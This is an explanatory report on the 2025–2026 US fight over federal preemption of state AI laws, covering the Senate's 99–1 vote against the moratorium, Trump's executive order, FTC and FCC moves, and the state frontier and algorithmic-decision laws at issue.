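# Democrats and federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025 onward

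## How can Washington override state AI laws, and which laws are at stake?

Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. In the United States, it has become central to the dispute over who should regulate artificial intelligence. Since May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and President Donald Trump have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, first through legislation and then through the executive branch as well. Most Democrats have resisted, and Democratic governors signed the state laws most often at issue. Some Democrats would accept a single national standard, but the party disagrees about whether it should let states keep stricter rules.

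### Where the power to preempt comes from

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it overrides conflicting state constitutions and statutes. Congress can bar states from legislating on certain topics entirely, the National Constitution Center explains, as long as the Constitution authorizes the federal law. Federal agencies can also preempt state law through regulations that Congress has authorized them to issue. The president has no comparable power. An executive order can tell federal officials to sue a state or withhold a grant, but it does not invalidate a state law or make one easier to challenge in court, as IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* noted about the order Trump signed in December 2025.

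Courts decide how much state law a federal statute overrides. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), judges look for Congress's purpose, mainly in the statute's text. The Supreme Court has at times also presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it makes that purpose clear. A state defending an AI consumer law can't count on this presumption, because the Court has applied it unevenly and, since 2016, lower courts have disagreed over whether it still holds for a statute with an explicit preemption clause.

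The plainest kind of preemption is express preemption, in which Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.), contains such a clause. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

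Conflict preemption applies, even without a preemption clause, when a company cannot obey both federal and state law or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. If a federal statute required AI developers to keep reports of security failures secret, and a state required them to publish the same reports, federal law would override the state's rule. Conflict preemption can also apply when a statute has a preemption clause. In a 2000 case about car safety, the Supreme Court held that federal rules overrode injury claims that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover. An AI statute with a narrow preemption clause might likewise override state laws that the clause does not list.

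In this dispute, a moratorium is a form of express preemption that bars states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, without requiring federal rules to replace them. In 2025, House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that restrict AI models or automated decision systems.

A federal floor is a national minimum standard that leaves states free to demand more, while a federal ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. ChangeLab Solutions gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may adopt stricter pollution standards than the federal one but not laxer ones. In AI, the deadline for reporting a serious safety incident is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A federal 15-day rule would leave New York's deadline in force if written as a floor and cancel it if written as a ceiling. The drafting difference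 can be small. Duke University (2022) defines a floor as a preemption clause plus a savings clause, a provision that exempts some state laws, in this case the stricter ones.

Washington can also attach conditions to federal money, so that a state can keep its AI law but loses a grant if it does. Trump's order of December 11, 2025 made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of BEAD, the roughly $42 billion federal broadband program. The Constitution limits this method too. Conditions must be unambiguous, must relate to the federal interest in the program and must not be so coercive that the state has no real choice, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI*.

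### The state laws

Thirty-eight states adopted or enacted AI measures in 2025, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in Route Fifty's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025). The preemption debate centers on a few laws from four states.

Colorado's law is the most cited, and accounts of it are the most often out of date. In 2024 Gov. Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the Colorado AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on AI. It required developers of "high-risk" systems to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in what a system recommends or decides. The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, and both the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which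 drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

The replacement applies from January 1, 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the duties:

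- Developers must give their business customers documentation of the tool's intended uses, training data categories and known limitations.
- Businesses that use the tool must tell people so, and must explain the tool's role within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone.
- People may ask for correction of wrong data and for a human to review the decision.

The state attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objected that the rewrite removes many safety and testing requirements.

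California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed instead at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and place the heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's SB 53 came first. Gov. Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Fines run up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects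 employees who report dangers.

Newsom had signed two narrower California laws in 2024, both about disclosure. Since January 1, 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a summary of their training data. SB 942 requires providers of generative AI services with more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool for detecting images, video and audio made by their systems, and to embed markers in that content showing that AI made it. AI Law Tracker lists August 2, 2026 as SB 942's start date.

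New York's RAISE Act was originally harsher than SB 53 but ended up close to it. Gov. Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, then signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. From January 1, 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and file ownership information with the state. The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

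The Illinois law goes furthest. Gov. JB Pritzker, also a Democrat, signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It largely copies the California and New York laws but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state had required. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit requirements follow a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text of the act limits "catastrophic risk" to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

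Illinois's law also lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter on incident reporting and audits and addresses catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. The bill passed the state House unanimously, and only five Republican senators opposed it; OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it regulates, supported it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

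Republican-led states have AI laws as well. In 2025 South Dakota's Republican governor, Larry Rhoden, signed a bill by Democratic state senator Liz Larson that banned using deepfakes (digitally altered photos or video) to influence an election. Late that year, lawmakers in Missouri, Ohio, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Texas and Utah proposed consumer protections, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an AI bill of rights. The White House has since put direct political pressure on its allies in Florida and Utah to hold back, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

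### The patchwork argument

Supporters of preemption call the differing state rules a "patchwork". In November 2025 Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Supporters' case starts with the cost of compliance, because a company that sells software nationwide has to track every state's definitions and deadlines, and a startup has fewer lawyers to do it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an AI policy advocacy group, granted that preemption would in principle spare small and medium-sized firms high compliance costs and help American companies compete abroad. Trump argues that China's Xi Jinping faces no such restraints and that American companies cannot seek approval from 50 different sources.

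The complaint applies to hiring tools, for example. California has separate rules on automated decisions, under its consumer privacy law, that start on the same day as Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California's rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in revenue, and only tools that make a decision without meaningful human involvement. Colorado's cover employers of any size, including nonprofits, if the tool's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. An employer hiring in both states has to deal with two sets of definitions and two kinds of notice.

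In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) also asked Colorado to allow at least twelve months between its final rules and the date the duties take effect, and criticized the state for not publishing an estimate of compliance costs.

The argument is weaker against the frontier laws. A startup with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from their heaviest duties, and the three statutes require mostly the same documents. They differ in some respects, such as reporting deadlines and the Illinois audit, but a company that has written a safety framework for California has done much of the work for New York. Even OpenAI, which prefers federal rules, told Illinois senators in April 2026 that aligned state laws could help create a de facto national direction.

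Opponents' basic objection to preemption is that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law to replace state laws. That was true in June 2025, when the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed the field, and it was still true in late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast found that the main attempts to override state laws over the preceding year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. In January 2027, the question passes to a House with a Democratic majority.

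The reply is a strong argument against a moratorium, which would remove the state rules without filling the gap. It does not defeat the case for a national standard, since Congress could fill the gap by passing a law.

### Attempts at preemption, May 2025 to December 2026

- **May 2025:** House Republicans propose a ten-year moratorium in the reconciliation bill, a tax and spending bill that the Senate could pass by simple majority.
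- **July 1, 2025:** The Senate votes 99–1 to strike the moratorium.
- **November 20, 2025:** Republicans in Congress try to add preemption to the NDAA, the annual defense bill, as Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, recounts.
- **December 10, 2025:** The House passes the defense bill without it.
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs an executive order directed against state AI laws.
- **January 9, 2026:** The Justice Department sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
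- **March 20, 2026:** The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
- **June 4, 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan release a draft bill with three years of preemption for state laws on AI model development.
- **July 1, 2026:** The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that federal law can impliedly preempt laws like Colorado's.
- **November 19, 2026:** Trahan publishes a summary of the FRONTIER Act calling for a federal floor, which would spare stricter state laws.

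## How did Democrats help defeat the moratorium in Congress in 2025?

The reconciliation bill could pass without Democratic votes, so Democrats needed Republican help to remove the moratorium from it. They got enough help in the Senate, but not in the House.

### The House version

House Republicans introduced the moratorium on May 12, 2025, and revised it before the floor vote. The version the House passed in *H.R. 1* would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". Automated decision systems included any process based on statistical modeling or data analytics that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Software that ranks job applicants would fit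 this definition, whether or not its maker calls it AI.

The bill spared any provision that carried a criminal penalty, and laws that made it easier to deploy AI. Its sponsors also meant to spare general laws, such as fraud statutes, that treat AI like any other tool. But the bill joined the conditions with "and", so on a literal reading a general law survived only if its primary purpose was also to make AI easier to deploy. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who defended the moratorium, said states could still enforce consumer laws against fraud and deception as long as those laws did not target AI specifically, according to *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

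Rep. Luz Rivas (D-Calif.) tried to strike the moratorium before the floor vote, but the House Rules Committee blocked the attempt. At a hearing the day before the vote, Rep. Lori Trahan, who would later write a federal AI bill with Obernolte, said that constituents wanted Congress to rein in tech companies, "not to give them blanket immunity". Obernolte argued that the moratorium would help small companies. He also blamed state legislatures for blocking a federal privacy law the year before, and expected them to block a federal AI law once they had their own frameworks to defend.

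The House passed the bill on the morning of May 22 by 215 to 214. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025) shows that all 212 Democrats who voted opposed it. Good Morning America (2025) reported that two Republicans, Thomas Massie and Warren Davidson, also voted against it, while a third, Andy Harris, voted present. Members were voting on the whole tax and spending package, so the tally doesn't indicate their views on AI.

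### Cruz ties the ban to broadband money

The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from reconciliation bills if they have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one. The Senate parliamentarian advises on which provisions qualify. A plain ban on state laws looked unlikely to pass this test. Sen. Bernie Moreno (R-Ohio) supported the ban because "you can't have a patchwork of 50 states", but he told the Associated Press he was unsure it could get through (Fortune, 2025).

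Sen. Ted Cruz (R-Texas), who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal funding. His June 5 text added $500 million for AI infrastructure to BEAD, the federal broadband program, and made eligibility depend on pausing state and local AI rules, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). In *Cruz releases reconciliation text with 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation* (2025), MLex interpreted the text as cutting off all BEAD funds to states that refused.

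On June 25 Cruz released a revision that called the ban a "temporary pause" but kept its ten-year length. His committee said the ban would apply only to states that chose to take some of the new $500 million. Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, replied that the bill "continues to hold $42 billion in BEAD funding hostage". Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported both statements.

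The June 25 text supported Cantwell's argument. It barred the government from committing money "made available to carry out this section" to any state that did not comply, and "this section" was the statute behind the whole $42.45 billion program. Cantwell used Utah as an example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The federal government had committed $317 million to Utah, but the state had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. Under the new wording, Utah could not commit that money until it certified that it was not enforcing its AI laws, even if it wanted none of the $500 million. The liberal Center for American Progress read the text the same way in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, added to the suspicion by posting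 that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which a voluntary program would not do.

The charge became much weaker two days later, on June 27, when Senate Republicans published a new text after the parliamentarian advised Cruz to rewrite the provision. The Center for American Progress acknowledged that the new text dealt with nearly every BEAD problem it had raised. The later compromise text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), attached the pause only to the new $500 million, but a state that took any of that money and then enforced its AI laws could still lose its existing grant as well.

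Cantwell continued to argue that the full $42.45 billion was at risk because Lutnick could distribute the new money by formula and refuse to approve the broadband plan of any state that turned it down. This was a prediction about how Lutnick would use his discretion, and the text alone does not settle it. Cruz's office replied that taking the money was voluntary and that Cantwell's office was "still wrong", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

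### The campaign against it

Sen. Edward Markey (D-Mass.), another member of the Commerce Committee, spoke against the House provision on the Senate floor on June 3. He held an online roundtable with advocates the next day, and on June 10 announced that he would offer an amendment to remove it, according to his office's *After Weeks of Markey Raising the Alarm, Senate Strikes AI Moratorium* (2025). His argument was mostly about children and the power of large companies. After the vote, he said Congress had refused to "sell out our kids and local communities" for the profit of "Big Tech billionaires". Markey did want federal rules, and had written the AI Civil Rights Act, which would make companies test algorithms for bias before and after using them in important decisions.

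Cantwell concentrated on consumer protection and on finding Republican allies. On June 11, she and the committee's other Democrats asked Cruz to hold a markup, a session to debate and amend the text. On June 18, she appeared with Sen. Marsha Blackburn (R-Tenn.) and their states' attorneys general, Nick Brown (D) and Jonathan Skrmetti (R). Cantwell said 24 states had passed AI laws the year before, filling a gap while Congress did nothing. Skrmetti said a ten-year ban would leave the public "at the mercy of the judgment of Big Tech". Blackburn, who supported the budget bill as a whole, objected that this kind of provision did not belong in it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). Cantwell also met the parliamentarian that day to discuss the provision.

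Blackburn had a local reason to object. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and the state's music industry had championed it.

State officials gave Republican senators more reason to oppose the moratorium. In May, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it. Seventeen Republican governors, a majority of the party's governors, later did the same, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. One prominent Democrat, Gov. Jared Polis of Colorado, supported the moratorium. By June 27, The Texas Tribune (2025) was describing a "rare alliance" of Democrats and hardline Republicans against Cruz.

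### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to cut the pause from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing certain kinds of general law, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, image or voice. But those laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

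Cantwell's broadest claim against the deal, made in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, was that it would still override state protections for consumers and children. She was right about the many state laws that apply only to AI. The new list of exemptions covered general laws, so it did not protect Colorado's AI Act, California's two disclosure laws, or the Utah and Maine laws on telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. States that accepted the money could not have enforced these laws for five years.

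The amendment's effect on child safety laws is harder to predict. Cantwell argued that a law against harmful recommendation algorithms necessarily burdens those algorithms, so a company could always call the burden undue. More than 130 advocacy groups made the same point in a statement reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Cruz maintained that the agreement "protected kids, protected the rights of creative artists". The amendment did not define "undue or disproportionate", so courts would have had to decide what it meant. Cantwell went too far in saying that states and parents would have to prove that a law was not too burdensome, since the text did not assign the burden of proof. But the amendment left out the House bill's exception for criminal penalties, which lends some support to her warning about state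 laws against sexual deepfakes.

Cantwell's weakest claim was about robocalls. She said the amendment would override state telemarketing laws, including a 1981 Arkansas law, because they single out automatic dialers. The amendment might well have covered a modern dialer that uses AI. But a machine that calls a list of numbers and plays a recording does not obviously use AI, or issue the kind of score or recommendation that would make it an "automated decision system".

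Cantwell also called the deal "Section 230 on steroids". Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, and critics in both parties blame it for making large platforms hard to sue. Cantwell argued that the deal would give companies similar protection for their own AI and algorithms, and that they would use it against pending lawsuits that accuse Meta, TikTok and Snapchat of designing products that harm children.

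The moratorium went further than Section 230 in one respect, because it concerned companies' own systems rather than other people's content. In most other ways it offered less protection. It would have lasted five years and would not have affected federal law, and by then it applied only to states that took the money. It also restricted what states could enforce, without mentioning private lawsuits. Its exceptions included "a body of common law", the judge-made law behind most injury claims, but only if that law passed the same burden test. A company could have cited this condition to argue that the moratorium also blocked private lawsuits, and the argument could have delayed cases even if it failed.

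### The 99–1 vote

Cantwell and Markey filed an amendment on June 30 to strike the whole provision. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, urged senators to support it and said it would count the vote in its ratings of them. That night Blackburn gave up her own compromise and joined Cantwell on an identical amendment. Blackburn said the compromise could let large tech companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", in a statement quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025). She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own preemptive laws on children's safety and privacy.

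Cruz told the Senate that the compromise would have "passed easily" and that President Trump had called it "terrific". He blamed its collapse on outside interests, including China, Gov. Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader, but did not mention the Republican governors. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Cruz voted with the majority and that only Thom Tillis (R-N.C.), who opposed the budget bill itself, voted no.

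The margin exaggerates how much opposition there was. Once Cruz had given up, his allies had no reason to keep voting for the moratorium. The contest was much closer a few hours earlier. Democrats and the independents who vote with them held 47 seats, and an amendment needs a majority, so they needed four Republicans. In *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Andrews counted exactly four who had openly opposed the provision from the start, including Blackburn. If she had kept to the deal and no other Republican had defected, the vote to strike the provision would have been 50–50, and a tie defeats an amendment. An unrelated Democratic amendment had failed that way earlier in the same session.

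Blackburn's change of mind was therefore probably decisive, but it mattered only because no Democratic senator would trade a vote for a softer moratorium. The Markup also attributed the result to a small Republican rebellion and united Democratic opposition. Cantwell also contributed by working publicly with Blackburn two weeks before the deal and having an amendment ready when it collapsed. It is not known how much Cantwell influenced Blackburn's decision. Musicians' and children's advocates were also pressing Blackburn, and Arkansas Governor Sanders gave Blackburn the credit.

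Cantwell treated the vote as both a victory for state regulation and an opening for federal legislation. She said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that it would allow senators to work on "a new federal framework on Artificial Intelligence" that protected consumers while keeping the United States ahead. She objected to suspending state laws while Congress had nothing to replace them. She did not say whether the framework should override stricter state laws, the question that later divided Democrats.

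### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again in November, this time through the NDAA, the annual defense bill. Trump himself had not commented publicly on the moratorium in the summer, but now he demanded a single federal standard. House Republican leaders sought to add preemption to the bill at his request.

Democrats raised much the same objections as before. Rep. Frank Pallone (D-N.J.), the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said on November 19 that Congress must "allow states to put in place safeguards that protect their residents". Sen. Jack Reed (D-R.I.), the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected party leaders to settle the matter, but said "we have to allow states to take the lead" because Congress had failed to produce suitable legislation. *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* (Duball) described congressional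 Democrats as "a firm no", especially on anything short of a negotiated bipartisan law.

On November 25, 36 attorneys general sent congressional leaders a new letter. They represented 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and included Republicans from Idaho, Louisiana, South Carolina, Tennessee and Utah. They argued that a broad ban would stop states from responding quickly to new dangers such as AI scams and harmful conversations with children, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*. They asked Congress to work with the states on federal rules instead.

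Democrats had more power over this bill than over the last one, because a defense bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and the 53 Republicans would have needed at least seven Democrats. The attempt never reached that vote, because Republicans were divided as well. Sanders and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed it, and Sen. Josh Hawley (R-Mo.), who had opposed the first moratorium, blamed industry lobbying for its return. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported on December 1 that congressional leaders were also unwilling to let a fight over AI sink the defense bill.

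The next day the House majority leader, Steve Scalise (R-La.), conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributed the failure to the sponsors' opening offer, which again proposed to override state laws without a serious federal standard and so united child safety groups, AI safety advocates, Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon and left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders in opposition. Scalise said Republicans were "still looking at other places" for the provision. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws nine days later.

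## How have Democrats answered Trump's order against state AI laws?

Trump's order of December 11, 2025, directs federal agencies to sue states, withhold grants and look for authority in existing statutes to preempt state laws. It also asks White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, but does not itself override any state law. Democrats have replied that only Congress can displace state law or attach new conditions to federal money. They have made this argument in agency filings and public statements, and some introduced a bill to cancel the order. Several Democratic-led states have continued to pass AI laws.

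Besides the patchwork argument, Trump gave two reasons for the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He said that some states push developers to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. The only law he singled out was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results".

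### Lawsuits against state laws

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Its lawyers may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The Justice Department can make these arguments in court without new power from Congress.

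Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026. It filed no lawsuits in its first months, partly because it expected the Commerce Department to identify targets first, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The order does not require it to wait.

The administration first went to court against state AI regulation in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. xAI had sued Colorado on April 9 over its original AI Act, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. In its announcement, the department made no claim about interstate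 commerce or preemption and did not mention the task force.

The case has made little progress since. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser (D), jointly asked for a pause because legislators might replace the act, which they did in May. An April 27 order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) requires xAI to ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the new law. Those rules were still proposals on October 26, when business groups asked Weiser to revise them, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

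Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was also on hold in October. The court's order covers possible violations up to 14 days after a ruling on the injunction. Colorado's new law could therefore take effect on January 1, 2027, before the state can enforce it, at least against xAI.

In a second case, the Justice Department backed xAI against Minnesota, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The Minnesota law bans AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law violated free speech. A federal judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling left the free speech question largely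 open. xAI appealed the same day, September 4, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

The Justice Department formed another AI task force in November 2026, but its job is to coordinate enforcement against AI misuse, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

### The Commerce list and the broadband money

Trump gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. At a minimum, the list must include laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The list has no legal force of its own, but the broadband penalty and the FCC's task both depend on it.

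By the same date, Commerce also had to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment" money from BEAD, the broadband program. This is money left over for purposes other than building networks. The penalty is narrower than the one in Sen. Ted Cruz's bill, which Sen. Maria Cantwell read in June 2025 as threatening construction money too. But Trump also told every agency to review its discretionary grants, which it has some freedom in awarding. Agencies had to determine whether they could deny these grants to states with conflicting AI laws, or require those states to promise not to enforce the laws while the grant lasts.

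Both the list and the notice were more than a month overdue on April 24, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). A White House official promised more progress in the following weeks and months. Broadband Breakfast's late November count of the main federal preemption attempts over the preceding year included neither the list nor the notice.

### The FCC and the FTC

Trump directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadband networks, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would override conflicting state laws and could threaten the safety reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. The order gives the FCC 90 days to start after the Commerce Department publishes its list.

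The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act, has gone further. Trump asked it to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. The FTC missed the March deadline but proposed a policy statement on July 1 and took comments until July 31 (Federal Trade Commission, 2026).

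The law firm Arnold & Porter explains the FTC's reasoning in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The agency argues that AI companies have led customers to expect output that serves the customers' objectives as accurately as possible, so a company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal deceives them, even if it was trying to comply with a state law. The FTC Act has no clause preempting state law, but the agency argues that it implicitly overrides any state law that requires such deception. Its main example is Colorado's replacement law, which it says might make developers liable when customers use their products in a discriminatory way.

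The last step is doubtful because the FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by prominently telling users what its model aims to do. A company that adjusts its model to prevent discrimination could disclose this and usually comply with both Colorado's law and the FTC's policy. The agency could still argue that Colorado's law obstructs the federal one by pushing developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. No court had tested the theory when Arnold & Porter wrote in late July. The digital rights group EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the statement, arguing that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced.

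### The legal case against the order

Democrats argue first that a president cannot preempt state law by executive order. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson (D), said, "If Congress wants a national framework for AI, it should pass one", as quoted in Kelley Drye's *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*.

Attorneys general made the same argument about agencies in a letter to the FCC on December 17, 2025, six days after Trump's order. The letter answered an inquiry the FCC had opened in September into whether state AI laws were hindering telecommunications, though people sometimes describe it as a reply to the order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia signed it, but New York's did not. All the signatories were Democrats except those from Tennessee and Utah.

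The letter, published as *Reply Comments of the States of Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware* and others (California Attorney General, 2025), makes three main arguments:

- The FCC relied on a statute that stops states from blocking telecommunications services. AI software uses telecommunications networks but is legally an "information service", which the FCC has no authority to regulate. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that where the FCC cannot regulate, it cannot preempt either.
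- Congress must be "unmistakably clear" before a federal statute upsets the usual balance between Washington and the states, and no statute gives the FCC clear power over state AI laws.
- AI is so widespread that the FCC's reading would let it override state rules almost anywhere. It could even stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief with citations invented by AI.

The case against the broadband penalty is similar, since Congress controls federal spending and an agency needs its authority to add a condition to a grant. In 2025 Congress considered tying BEAD broadband money to state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. That vote makes it harder for Commerce to claim that Congress had already granted this power, though it doesn't settle what the existing BEAD statute allows.

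The order's wording already addresses some of these objections. The BEAD penalty applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", agencies must first determine whether they may add conditions to other grants, and the whole order is subject to "applicable law". Trump did not claim that a president can cancel a state law. The administration argues that some state laws are already invalid because they burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal law, and that judges should strike them down.

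A 2023 Supreme Court decision weakens the claim about interstate commerce. The Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork sold in the state, and refused to treat a state law as almost automatically invalid just because it affects business practices elsewhere. A company could still argue that a particular AI law discriminates against out-of-state firms or burdens commerce far more than it helps residents, but the inconvenience of 50 sets of rules would probably not be enough. It is also hard to argue that state laws conflict with federal law while Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, which is why the FTC's theory matters.

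The Democratic case is much weaker against lawsuits like the one in Colorado. A court can strike down a state law that violates equal protection or free speech even if Congress has not passed an AI law, so Colorado would have to defend its law on the merits.

### Governors, attorneys general and legislatures

California Gov. Gavin Newsom accused Trump and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, of running a con. State Sen. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, promised to fight the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the FCC's inquiry "a dangerous overreach of their authority" in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General, 2025). In 2026 Colorado's Weiser led a similar letter to the FCC, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*.

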